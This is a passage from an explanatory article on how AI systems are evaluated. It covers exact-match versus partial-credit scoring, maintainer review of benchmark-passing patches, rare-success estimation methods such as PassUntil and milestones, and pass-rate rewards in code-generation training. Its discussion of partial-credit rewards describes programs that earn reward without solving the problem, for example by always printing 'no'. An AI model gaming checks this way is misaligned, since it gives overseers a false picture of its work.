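The formula also treats every deliverable that doesn't win as worthless, like system A's failures. When other experts rated GPT-5's losses, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the work was usable but the human's was better. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic. If a professional had to redo only those, the same formula would make work with GPT-5 about 2.2 times as fast as work by hand. But the experts rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, and the calculation leaves out the damage that such mistakes could do.

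A small software study in METR's *Research Update* comes closer to system B. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote patches (changes to the code), and METR ran the tests the projects' own developers had written for each task. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that the projects could adopt without further work.

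By that standard, the agent's success rate was zero. But METR estimated that a person could make the average patch ready to merge in 42 minutes, and that the four patches that had passed the tests needed only 26. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent would save time on an average patch if a developer could understand it and find its faults in less than about 36 minutes. METR calls its estimates very rough. The tasks also came from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

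### Passing the tests and satisfying the user

Accuracy is a proxy for usefulness, because the check for correctness may cover only part of what the user needs. All four of METR's test-passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or typing rules. These problems were roughly as common among the patches that failed the tests. The automatic score gave no partial credit for the functions it tested, but it provided almost no information about the other requirements.

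METR later examined the gap on a larger scale, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems scored by automatic tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each PR.

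The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. With the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other parts of the code and failure to solve the original problem.

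Most of this gap remained when METR applied a standard that was more lenient about finishing touches. The maintainers had also rated, from 0 to 100%, how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches scored 80% or more. When METR counted every patch above that level as a pass, the models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automatic tests.

Like exact match, the acceptance rate can hide progress. It barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, although many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online post about METR's results, concluded that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. A reply to the post attributed part of this apparent lack of improvement to the choice of models. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly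 than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. They had one attempt each, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The reviews were also not fully realistic, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also reject good work, because developers often write them to check one particular change and not every valid solution. METR found such a case on only 1 of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests.

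The Remote Labor Index uses human acceptance as its main score. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Reviewers compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They can rate it as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, but the automation rate counts the last two ratings equally. This makes it a threshold metric, even though work that exceeds the standard is often more useful than work that only meets it.

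The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but that figure covers only the first 218 projects. The newer models also had better tools and larger budgets, so the increase does not come from the models alone.

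Scale Labs also publishes an Elo score, a rating like those used in chess, based on which of two AI deliverables is closer to completion and better in quality. By this measure, the early models improved steadily even while almost all of their projects failed. The automation rate is more relevant to a client who needs finished work, but a developer can learn more from the Elo score about which failed attempts were better.

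Neither score measures how much time or money it would take to repair a failed project. Scale Labs calculates cost savings as if a failed project saved nothing, which is the assumption behind system A. Its analysis found poor quality in 45.6% of failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. A client might need only a few minutes to supply a missing file, but would probably have to commission a replacement for an amateurish 3D model. Both projects count as complete failures in the automation rate.

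The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge in place of human reviewers. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 3.3% of projects from four earlier systems, the same share that people had accepted. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use such a judge to tell which of two models is better, but a client who trusted its acceptance rates would expect two to three times as much usable work as people found.

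For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to discover this. The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to the judge's limited ability to operate professional software, a weakness shared by the agents it assesses.

Whether people accept a piece of work depends on its presentation as well as its correctness. On GDPval's 220 tasks, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables as good as or better than a professional's, the highest share of any model. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate, so GPT-5 might have come first on a test of facts and calculations alone.

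People also disagree about what is acceptable. Human experts agreed with each other on 71% of GDPval comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with them on 66%. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement for the Remote Labor Index, but nearly every project fails, so even two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

### Conditions for requiring exact correctness

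Exact correctness is the right target when people or programs use the output unchecked and cannot tolerate an error. If software sends a model's number straight to a payment system, even a slightly wrong number results in an incorrect payment. If a clerk checks the model's draft invoice against the order before sending it, the time the clerk needs to find and correct mistakes also matters.

Checking does not help much when faults are hard to find. In the example, system B lost its advantage once finding and fixing its fault cost more than 40, well below the cost of redoing the whole job. A misspelt name in a letter is easy to see and correct, but if a long financial model has a wrong assumption early on, the reviewer may have to reconstruct most of the work. To measure this, an evaluator can time repairs as well as count faulty answers.

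Exact correctness is a reasonable target for a chain of steps when each step depends on the one before, unless a later step reliably catches errors. If a spreadsheet contains ten independent entries, nine correct ones may be worth about nine tenths of the full set. But if each entry is calculated from the one before, an error in the second can make the last nine wrong.

Exact match is easy to apply when a question has only one correct answer, but a near miss can still be useful. A city has one true population on a given day, but an estimate within 1% is good enough for most purposes. A password that is 99% correct, however, does not work. Some tasks require full correctness even though they have more than one correct answer. Programmers can write a sorting function in many ways, but each version must put every list in the right order, so an evaluator has to test the function's output instead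 of comparing its code with a reference solution.

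## Measuring very low success rates without changing the metric

When a model scores zero on exact match, an evaluator can switch to a smoother metric or keep exact match and collect more answers. Collecting more answers can reveal a small success rate that a shorter test missed, and it keeps the metric that matters to people who need fully correct answers.

### How many answers a test needs

The resolution of a test is the smallest success rate that it can tell apart from zero. On n questions the lowest possible score above zero is 1/n, which Schaeffer and colleagues take as the resolution. But a model with a true success rate of 1/n still has about a 37% chance of failing every question. To find out which rates a score of zero rules out, suppose that a model succeeds with probability p on each of n independent trials. It fails all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5%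 gives a 95% upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Number of questions | Lowest score above zero | Upper bound after zero successes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | Less than 0.01% |

Suppose one model has a true success rate of 0.01% and another has 1%. On a 100-question test, both will score zero more than a third of the time, although the second model is a hundred times more likely to get an answer right.

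Schaeffer and colleagues attribute apparent jumps to small test sets as well as to the choice of metric. So they generated additional sums and products for the GPT-3 models, and all four models scored above chance on exact accuracy. Long answers can require very large test sets. The model in the earlier example, which gets 2 in 100,000 five-token answers right, would need about 150,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one success. A program can generate that many sums, but writing that many exam questions by hand is impractical.

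An evaluator who cannot add questions can ask the same ones repeatedly, provided the model samples its answers (greedy decoding would normally return the same answer every time). If a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, its average success rate on those questions is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The evaluator learns much less about questions outside the test. If the model could reliably solve 1% of all questions of this kind, a random set of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing none that it can solve.

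### Sampling until the model passes

A fixed number of attempts is wasteful on easy questions and may be too small for hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let the number vary. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows for each question:

1. Sample an answer from the model and check it.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, or until the number of draws reaches a cap.
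3. Estimate the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of draws.

If the second pass comes on the 4,000th draw, the estimate is 2/4,000, or 0.05%. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and the cap to a large number such as 100,000.

For a true success rate p, and ignoring the cap, the standard results for this kind of sampling are

average number of draws = r/p

relative error ≈ √((1 − p)/r), or about 1/√r when passes are rare

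The relative error therefore depends on how many passes the evaluator waits for, while the cost rises in inverse proportion to the success rate.

| True success rate | Average draws for r = 2 (error about 71%) | Average draws for r = 100 (error about 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 200,000 | 10 million |

The resolution is infinite only if the evaluator can draw unlimited samples. With a cap of 100,000 samples, the model may still have a success rate of up to 0.003% on a question it never passes.

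Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is a maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed number of draws most probable. But when r is small, the estimate is too high on average because a lucky early pass raises it a lot. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7% with r = 1 and about 0.2% with r = 2. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias but requires at least two passes.

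To forecast larger models, Hu and colleagues derive a scaling law from the same reasoning that gave the formula for exact-match accuracy:

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are positive constants fitted to the data. If the law holds, log(−log(success rate)) falls in a straight line as log N rises. The researchers trained two series of models with different data, fitted the law to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the score of a model with 2.4 billion. They made this prediction in two ways, using the average score on each task and fitting a separate curve to each question.

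| Task and model series | Measured rate | Error of forecast from average scores | Error of forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The 0.05% deviation reported in the abstract is the best of these results. All the forecasts also cover a short distance, since the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used for fitting. The measurements are still valuable, because a conventional test might have shown nothing to extrapolate from. A model with a success rate of 0.35% would score zero about 70% of the time if it attempted each of 100 questions once. For the per-question forecasts, however, Hu and colleagues used a smoother metric, the loss on the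 reference answer, to estimate the success rate on questions with too few passes.

More draws did not make every ability predictable. Of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, five showed what Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence, in which success rates rise smoothly but faster than the scaling law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models produced no passes in 100,000 draws, leaving gaps in the curve.

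Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step of a task follows their law, the total success rate grows more slowly than the law predicts, because easy steps improve the total at first and the hardest step then holds it back. Multiple steps therefore do not explain this acceleration under their law. They suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve for two such mechanisms fitted the data better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so the closer fit is weak evidence. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves after measuring the scores and do not claim to have predicted the scores.

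### Forecasts from repeated attempts

OpenAI had published a similar forecast earlier in 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The quantity it predicted was the mean logarithm of the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

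Here C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes problems that small models seem unable to solve at all, where a forecast would best test emergence. As with average log-likelihood, two models with the same mean log pass rate can differ in their share of correct answers, so forecasting that share also requires knowing how pass rates vary between problems.

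In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate. They used partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open models, to predict the largest model's pass rate on 128 problems from GSM8K. With a single attempt per problem, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the data included a model trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. The error in the negative logarithm of the pass rate was then about 10%, so for a true rate of 5% the forecast would be between 3.7% and 6.7%. OpenAI's forecast covered a much larger gap in compute, a factor of 1,000, but OpenAI had selected problems with measurable pass rates.

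Researchers also try to predict how often a model will succeed if it can make many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the expected share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that using the observed success rate for p gives a biased estimate. For example, if a model succeeds once in 10 attempts, using 0.1 for p gives a pass@5 of 41%. The unbiased estimate is 50%, the share of all possible groups of five of those attempts that contain the success.

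The unbiased estimate of pass@k requires at least k attempts per problem. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k from fewer attempts in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and give the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests (where success means getting the model to comply), they compared forecasts from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which either underestimated success at high k or sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

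Under a beta distribution, every problem has a success rate above zero, so the forecast approaches 100% as k grows, even if the model can never solve some problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not check their forecasts for success rates below about 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not apply to an agent that learns from its failures.

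### Multiplying the success rates of milestones

For much rarer events, direct sampling requires too many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which PassUntil with r = 2 would need an average of two billion draws. The paper instead sets a series of score levels, estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before, and multiplies these chances.

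Phuong and colleagues proposed a similar method for AI agents in 2024. An evaluator divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(last milestone, given all before it)

The milestones here are used to estimate the rate of complete success, not to award partial credit. If a task has five milestones with a 20% success rate each, the agent completes the whole task on average once in 3,125 attempts. With 100 runs from each milestone, 500 in total, the estimate of this rate has a relative error of about 47%. Measuring the rate equally well by running the whole task would take about 14,400 attempts.

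Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared milestone-based estimates of success rates with directly measured rates in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They gave agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo ten multi-step tasks, with 100 runs of each whole task and 100 starting from each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When they judged only the final answer, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated the agents' success rates.

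The main reason is that an agent can reach the right answer without passing the milestones in the prescribed order. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and they expect larger errors on complex work such as debugging, where there are many places to start. Agents could also solve the chosen tasks often enough to measure in 100 runs, so the experiment could not test the method at the very low success rates where evaluators most need it.

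Starting each milestone from a prepared solution can also lead to an underestimate. Suppose an agent understands a piece of software in 10% of runs, and completes both milestones in those runs and neither in the others. Measured separately from prepared solutions, each milestone would have a 10% success rate, giving a product of 1%, while the true rate of completing both is 10%. Starting later milestones from the agent's own successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, can preserve this correlation between milestones.

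In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what an evaluator can conclude if the agent fails at every milestone. Their example is a task from Phuong and colleagues with four milestones. Two Gemini models failed each milestone ten times. Forty failures at the whole task would show, with 97.5% confidence, that the success rate is below 8.8%. If the forty failures are instead divided equally between the four milestones, the upper bound under the milestone method's assumptions is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 1 in 16,600.

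This bound applies to one complete attempt at the task, but a deployed agent may try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries at individual milestones the agent can make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and is no more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points.

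### When a rare success counts

Finer measurement is most useful when guessing almost never works. An evaluator needs about 3,000 answers to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it takes about 750,000 answers to distinguish 25.1% from the 25% expected from guessing, allowing two standard errors. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict PassUntil to tasks on which random answers score zero. They also removed film titles such as "It" from Emoji Movie, because a model could produce such common words by luck.

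Each draw also needs a check, and the checker has to make fewer mistakes than the model has successes. Suppose a model is right once in 10,000 attempts, and an automatic test accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right, and the measured success rate will be about 11 times the true rate. More sampling reduces the random error in this estimate but not the error from the checker.

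A programmer with a reliable test can use a model that succeeds once in 10,000 draws, if generating that many is practical, because the programmer can use the test to find the program that works. The same success rate is useless to someone who asks for a diagnosis and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Harmful behaviour, however, can do damage whether or not anyone recognises it. If a model shows none in 10,000 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 cases in a million uses.

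## When a linear score can predict exact correctness

When a model succeeds too rarely for an evaluator to measure its exact accuracy directly, or does not exist yet, the evaluator can try to estimate that accuracy from a smoother score, called a proxy. The evaluator measures the proxy, or extrapolates it from earlier models, and then converts it into a predicted accuracy with a function called a link.

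Suppose one generation of a model makes an average of 4 errors in five-token answers and the next makes 2. A forecaster expects the average to halve again, to 1. If errors are independent and equally likely at every token, the link is the p^L formula written in terms of errors:

accuracy = (1 − e/L)^L

Here e is the average number of errors per answer and L is the number of tokens. The formula gives accuracies of 0.03%, 8% and 33% for the three generations. Extending a straight line through the first two accuracies would have given about 16% for the third. The relationship between errors and accuracy is far from linear, but a forecaster who knows its shape can still use errors to predict accuracy.

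The link has to be monotone, so that a better value of the proxy never means lower accuracy. It also has to be the same for the new model as for the models that supplied the data. Finally, the forecaster has to know the link in the range that matters, which earlier models may not have reached. For example, p⁵ and p¹⁰ are both about 1% or less when p is 0.4 or less, so they are hard to distinguish on a 100-question test, but at p = 0.9 they are 59% and 35%.

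A linear score that correlated strongly with exact accuracy among past models may not predict the accuracy of the next one. Almost every score improves as models grow, so two scores can rise together even if neither determines the other. The next model may also differ in a way that changes the relationship. For example, if it has learned to check its work, it may fully correct most flawed answers but leave a few badly wrong. It would then have higher accuracy than an earlier model with the same average number of errors per answer.

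### What an average number of errors reveals

Without an assumption about how errors are spread over the answers, their average number only limits accuracy to a range. Let M be the largest number of errors that an answer can contain, and w the share of answers that are wrong. Every wrong answer has at least one error and at most M, so the average e lies between w and M × w. Since accuracy is 1 − w,

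1 − e ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − e/M

When e is greater than 1, the lower limit is zero. If M = 5 and e = 0.5, accuracy can range from 50%, when half the answers contain one error each, to 90%, when a tenth of the answers are wrong in all five places. If errors are independent, accuracy is 59%.

| Average errors in a five-token answer | Lowest possible accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent | Highest possible accuracy |
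|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The range is widest when answers contain one error on average, and it is narrow for models that rarely make mistakes. When errors are rare, few answers contain more than one, so the independent figure is close to the lower limit. Accuracy can then be well above the independent figure if errors cluster, but not far below it.

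Ranking two models by their average number of errors per answer can also put the one with more wrong answers first. A model that averages 0.4 errors gets 60% of its answers right if each wrong answer contains one error. A model that averages 0.5 gets 90% right if all its errors fall in a tenth of its answers.

With token edit distance, M has no fixed value because a model can add any number of unwanted tokens. A model that gets 99 out of 100 answers right and adds 50 unwanted tokens to the last one also averages 0.5 edits. The lower limit still holds, but the upper limit applies only if the evaluator caps the distance.

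### What an average rubric score reveals

The same reasoning applies to scores for partly completed tasks. In *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on tasks with four objects, such as moving them from a basket to a counter. The arm earns 0 points for an object it fails to lift, 0.8 for one it lifts but does not place stably, and 1 for one that ends up stably in the right area. Completing the whole task adds one point, and the score is the total divided by five.

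A completed run therefore scores 1, while a failed run misses the extra point and can score at most 0.8. If S is the average score,

5S − 4 ≤ completion rate ≤ S

and the lower limit is zero when S is below 0.8. An average of 0.64 fits any completion rate from 0% to 64%. A robot that lifts all four objects in every run and never places one scores 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64 without completing anything. A robot that finishes 64% of its runs and lifts nothing in the others has the same average.

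If the average score is 0.9, the completion rate must be between 50% and 90%. More detail about the rubric can narrow this range. For example, when the task is to move objects, a run fails only if at least one object is not in place, so a failed run can score at most 0.76. An average of 0.9 then implies a completion rate of at least 58%.

Zhao and colleagues report success rates for their simulated tasks but average scores for the physical robot. Their training method makes a robot propose more varied actions, so that a verifier, which scores the actions and picks one, has better ones to choose from. The method raised the average score on the physical tasks by 10.3 points with one verifier and by 5.0 points with another. A rise from 0.64 to 0.74, for example, could accompany a higher completion rate, the same rate or a lower one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the completion rate can't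 be calculated from the average and has to come from a record of whether each run finished.

### How uncertainty grows through the link

Even if the formula linking the linear score to exact accuracy is exactly right, a small error in the score can become a large error in the forecast. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with the same independent chance p of success, and a forecaster estimates p as 0.95, give or take 0.02.

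| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 54% |

The link multiplies a small error in p by its slope, L × p^(L−1). With L = 20, the slope at p = 0.95 is about 7.5, so a one-point error in p changes the forecast by about 7.5 points. At p = 0.99 the slope is 16.5. Forecasts of near-perfect performance on long tasks therefore need very precise estimates of the success rate per step.

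Estimating p to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, takes about 460 scored steps, or 23 attempts at the whole task. Counting only complete successes in the same 23 attempts would give the completion rate to within about 20 percentage points. The proxy is only slightly more precise in this case.

The proxy helps much more when success is rare. If p is 0.7, the agent completes all 20 steps in 0.08% of attempts. Scoring the steps in 23 attempts would put the completion rate between about 0.02% and 0.26%. Counting complete successes would almost certainly give zero out of 23, which shows only that the rate is below about 12%. But the extra precision depends on the steps being independent, and on being able to score later steps after an earlier one has failed.

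The link between per-step success and exact accuracy may also be uncertain. If an agent recovers from some mistakes, or if some steps are trivial, the effective number of steps may be 15 instead of 20, and the forecast at p = 0.95 rises from 36% to 46%. With 25 effective steps, it falls to 28%. More data on the success rate per step would not remove this uncertainty, which comes from the exponent, the effective number of steps.

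Averaging the proxy over questions before applying the link causes another error. Suppose each step always succeeds on half the questions and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half. The average p is 0.95, so the link predicts an exact accuracy of 36%. But the model gets all of the first half right and about 12% of the second, or 56% overall. Applying the link to each question and then averaging gives the right answer, if the evaluator has enough data on each question.

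### Where the link held and where it failed

For arithmetic, the link between edit distance and accuracy held approximately. In the GPT-3 experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, both scores changed with answer length roughly as they would if errors were independent. They compared the shapes of the curves but did not forecast a new model's accuracy.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried the same proxy on word unscrambling, a BIG-Bench task in which a model rearranges jumbled letters into a word. They tested models from families such as Llama, Pythia and Qwen. As training compute increased, exact-match accuracy stayed flat and then rose sharply, while edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. If accuracy changes while edit distance stays the same, no function of edit distance can reproduce the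 change.

Wu and Lo also divided the questions into easy, medium and hard groups. Above about 3 × 10²¹ operations of training compute, the three groups had similar edit distances, and a harder group sometimes did better than an easier one. Edit distance was only weakly correlated with exact match. They concluded that edit distance is not a good measure of progress on such tasks.

The reason may lie in the task. Suppose a model has to turn "pplea" into "apple", and we count edits in letters for simplicity. A model that copies the jumble unchanged is only two edits from the answer, because the last letter has to be deleted and inserted at the front. The answer "ample" is one edit away, although it uses a letter that isn't in the jumble. Neither distance shows how close the model is to solving the puzzle. In a sum, by contrast, a model can work out most of the digits correctly and still get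 one wrong, so the number of wrong digits better indicates how much of the work it can do.

Wu and Lo then tried a substitute score, which used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that turns text and images into lists of numbers, to measure how similar an output was to the correct word. An output scored zero if it contained any character not in the correct word. The new score clearly separated the easy, medium and hard questions but correlated poorly with exact match. According to Wu and Lo, even a precise forecast of this score would be too noisy to be useful after conversion into accuracy.

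Wu and Lo had more success with multiple-choice questions. Their proxy, a variant of the Brier score, is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option divided by the total probability of all the options. Higher scores are better. The relation between this score and accuracy was nearly linear on MMLU and two BIG-Bench tasks (arithmetic, and questions in Persian). They fitted the line using only models below the compute level at which accuracy began to rise, and it also described the larger models well.

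The definition of the score does not guarantee that it predicts correctness. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 scores −0.36 whether its answer is right or wrong. It answers correctly if three wrong options get 0.2 each, and incorrectly if a single wrong option gets 0.6. The score predicted correctness here because the models spread probability over the wrong options in similar enough ways, and a model trained differently might not.

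The proxy rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, so a reliable link between the proxy and accuracy was also not enough for a forecast. Wu and Lo found that the models' scores on hard questions fell before they rose, while their scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. These trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models, so Wu and Lo extrapolated scores on the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions separately, averaged the results and converted the average into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, which an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed.

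The evidence for this forecast is weaker than the evidence for the link. Wu and Lo chose the shapes of their curves after seeing how scores on easy and hard questions changed, and more flexible curves generally forecast badly. They also located the start of the rise by eye, using accuracy results that a real forecaster would not have yet.

### When closeness becomes the goal

A linear score that predicts exact accuracy in existing models can stop predicting it once developers train models to improve that score. Reinforcement learning can test this directly, because it makes high-reward outputs more likely and the researcher decides whether to reward near misses.

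Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used two rewards to train language models to write programs. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward was the share of tests passed. During training, a model wrote 16 programs for each problem. If none of them passed every test, the all-or-nothing reward was zero for the whole group and the model learned nothing from that problem. With the pass-rate reward, the model could still learn from the differences between partly successful programs.

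Li and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each program's reward with the average for its group. They repeated the experiment on one model with a related algorithm, RLOO. They then tested the models on 403 new problems, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16).

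| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing reward | pass@1, share of tests | pass@16, all-or-nothing reward | pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

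With one attempt, the two rewards gave almost the same result in three of the four comparisons, and rewarding the share of tests passed did worse in the fourth. With 16 attempts, this partial credit did worse in every comparison, by about 2 percentage points. That difference is only about eight problems, so the results are stronger evidence that partial credit didn't help than that it did harm.

Partial credit did provide more information. In groups where rewards differed, 47.2% of the programs received a reward between 0 and 1. With GRPO, the first model also improved faster early in training with partial credit, but this advantage later faded. By the end of training, either both versions of that model could solve a given training problem or neither could, for 97% of the problems.

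Li and colleagues call the share of tests passed a "miscalibrated surrogate" for progress towards a correct program. A slow brute-force program may pass all the tests with small inputs, but making it fast enough for the rest would require a different method. It gets more reward than a program that has the right method but fails nearly every test because of one small bug, even though the program with the bug is closer to being correct. If 60% of a problem's tests have the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" gets a reward of 0.6 without solving anything.

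GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides each program's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program passes 10% of the tests and the other 15 pass none, training reinforces that program as strongly as it would a fully correct program among 15 complete failures. Different partly correct programs can also produce conflicting updates, which Li and colleagues argue tend to cancel out.

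Starting with partial credit and then removing it did not help either. For the first third of training, Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed, and after that they rewarded only full passes. The first model finished at 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost exactly the same as when it was trained with the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Giving more weight to harder tests also did not beat the all-or-nothing reward.

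*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a simpler example of a model whose outputs get closer to correct without becoming fully correct. The model had to satisfy two constraints, and in one version it earned half a point for each. When it was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other at the start, it could learn the easier one and stop there. Rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both, provided it sometimes did so at the start, because otherwise there would be nothing to reward.

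Selection can have a similar effect without any training on the proxy. If a developer compares many versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest average error, the choice favours versions that make small errors on many answers as well as versions that are more often exactly right. A link between average error and exact accuracy fitted to all the versions may then overestimate the accuracy of the one selected. To check, the developer has to measure that version's exact accuracy on questions not used in the selection.

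## How well smoother scores forecast accuracy as models grow

In his 2023 post on emergent abilities, Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth proxies can predict exact-match or multiple-choice performance. The year before, he and his co-authors had looked at one such proxy, the loss on the correct answer. It improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance, so accuracy did not reflect some of their progress. But they could not tell from the loss at what model size accuracy would start to rise.

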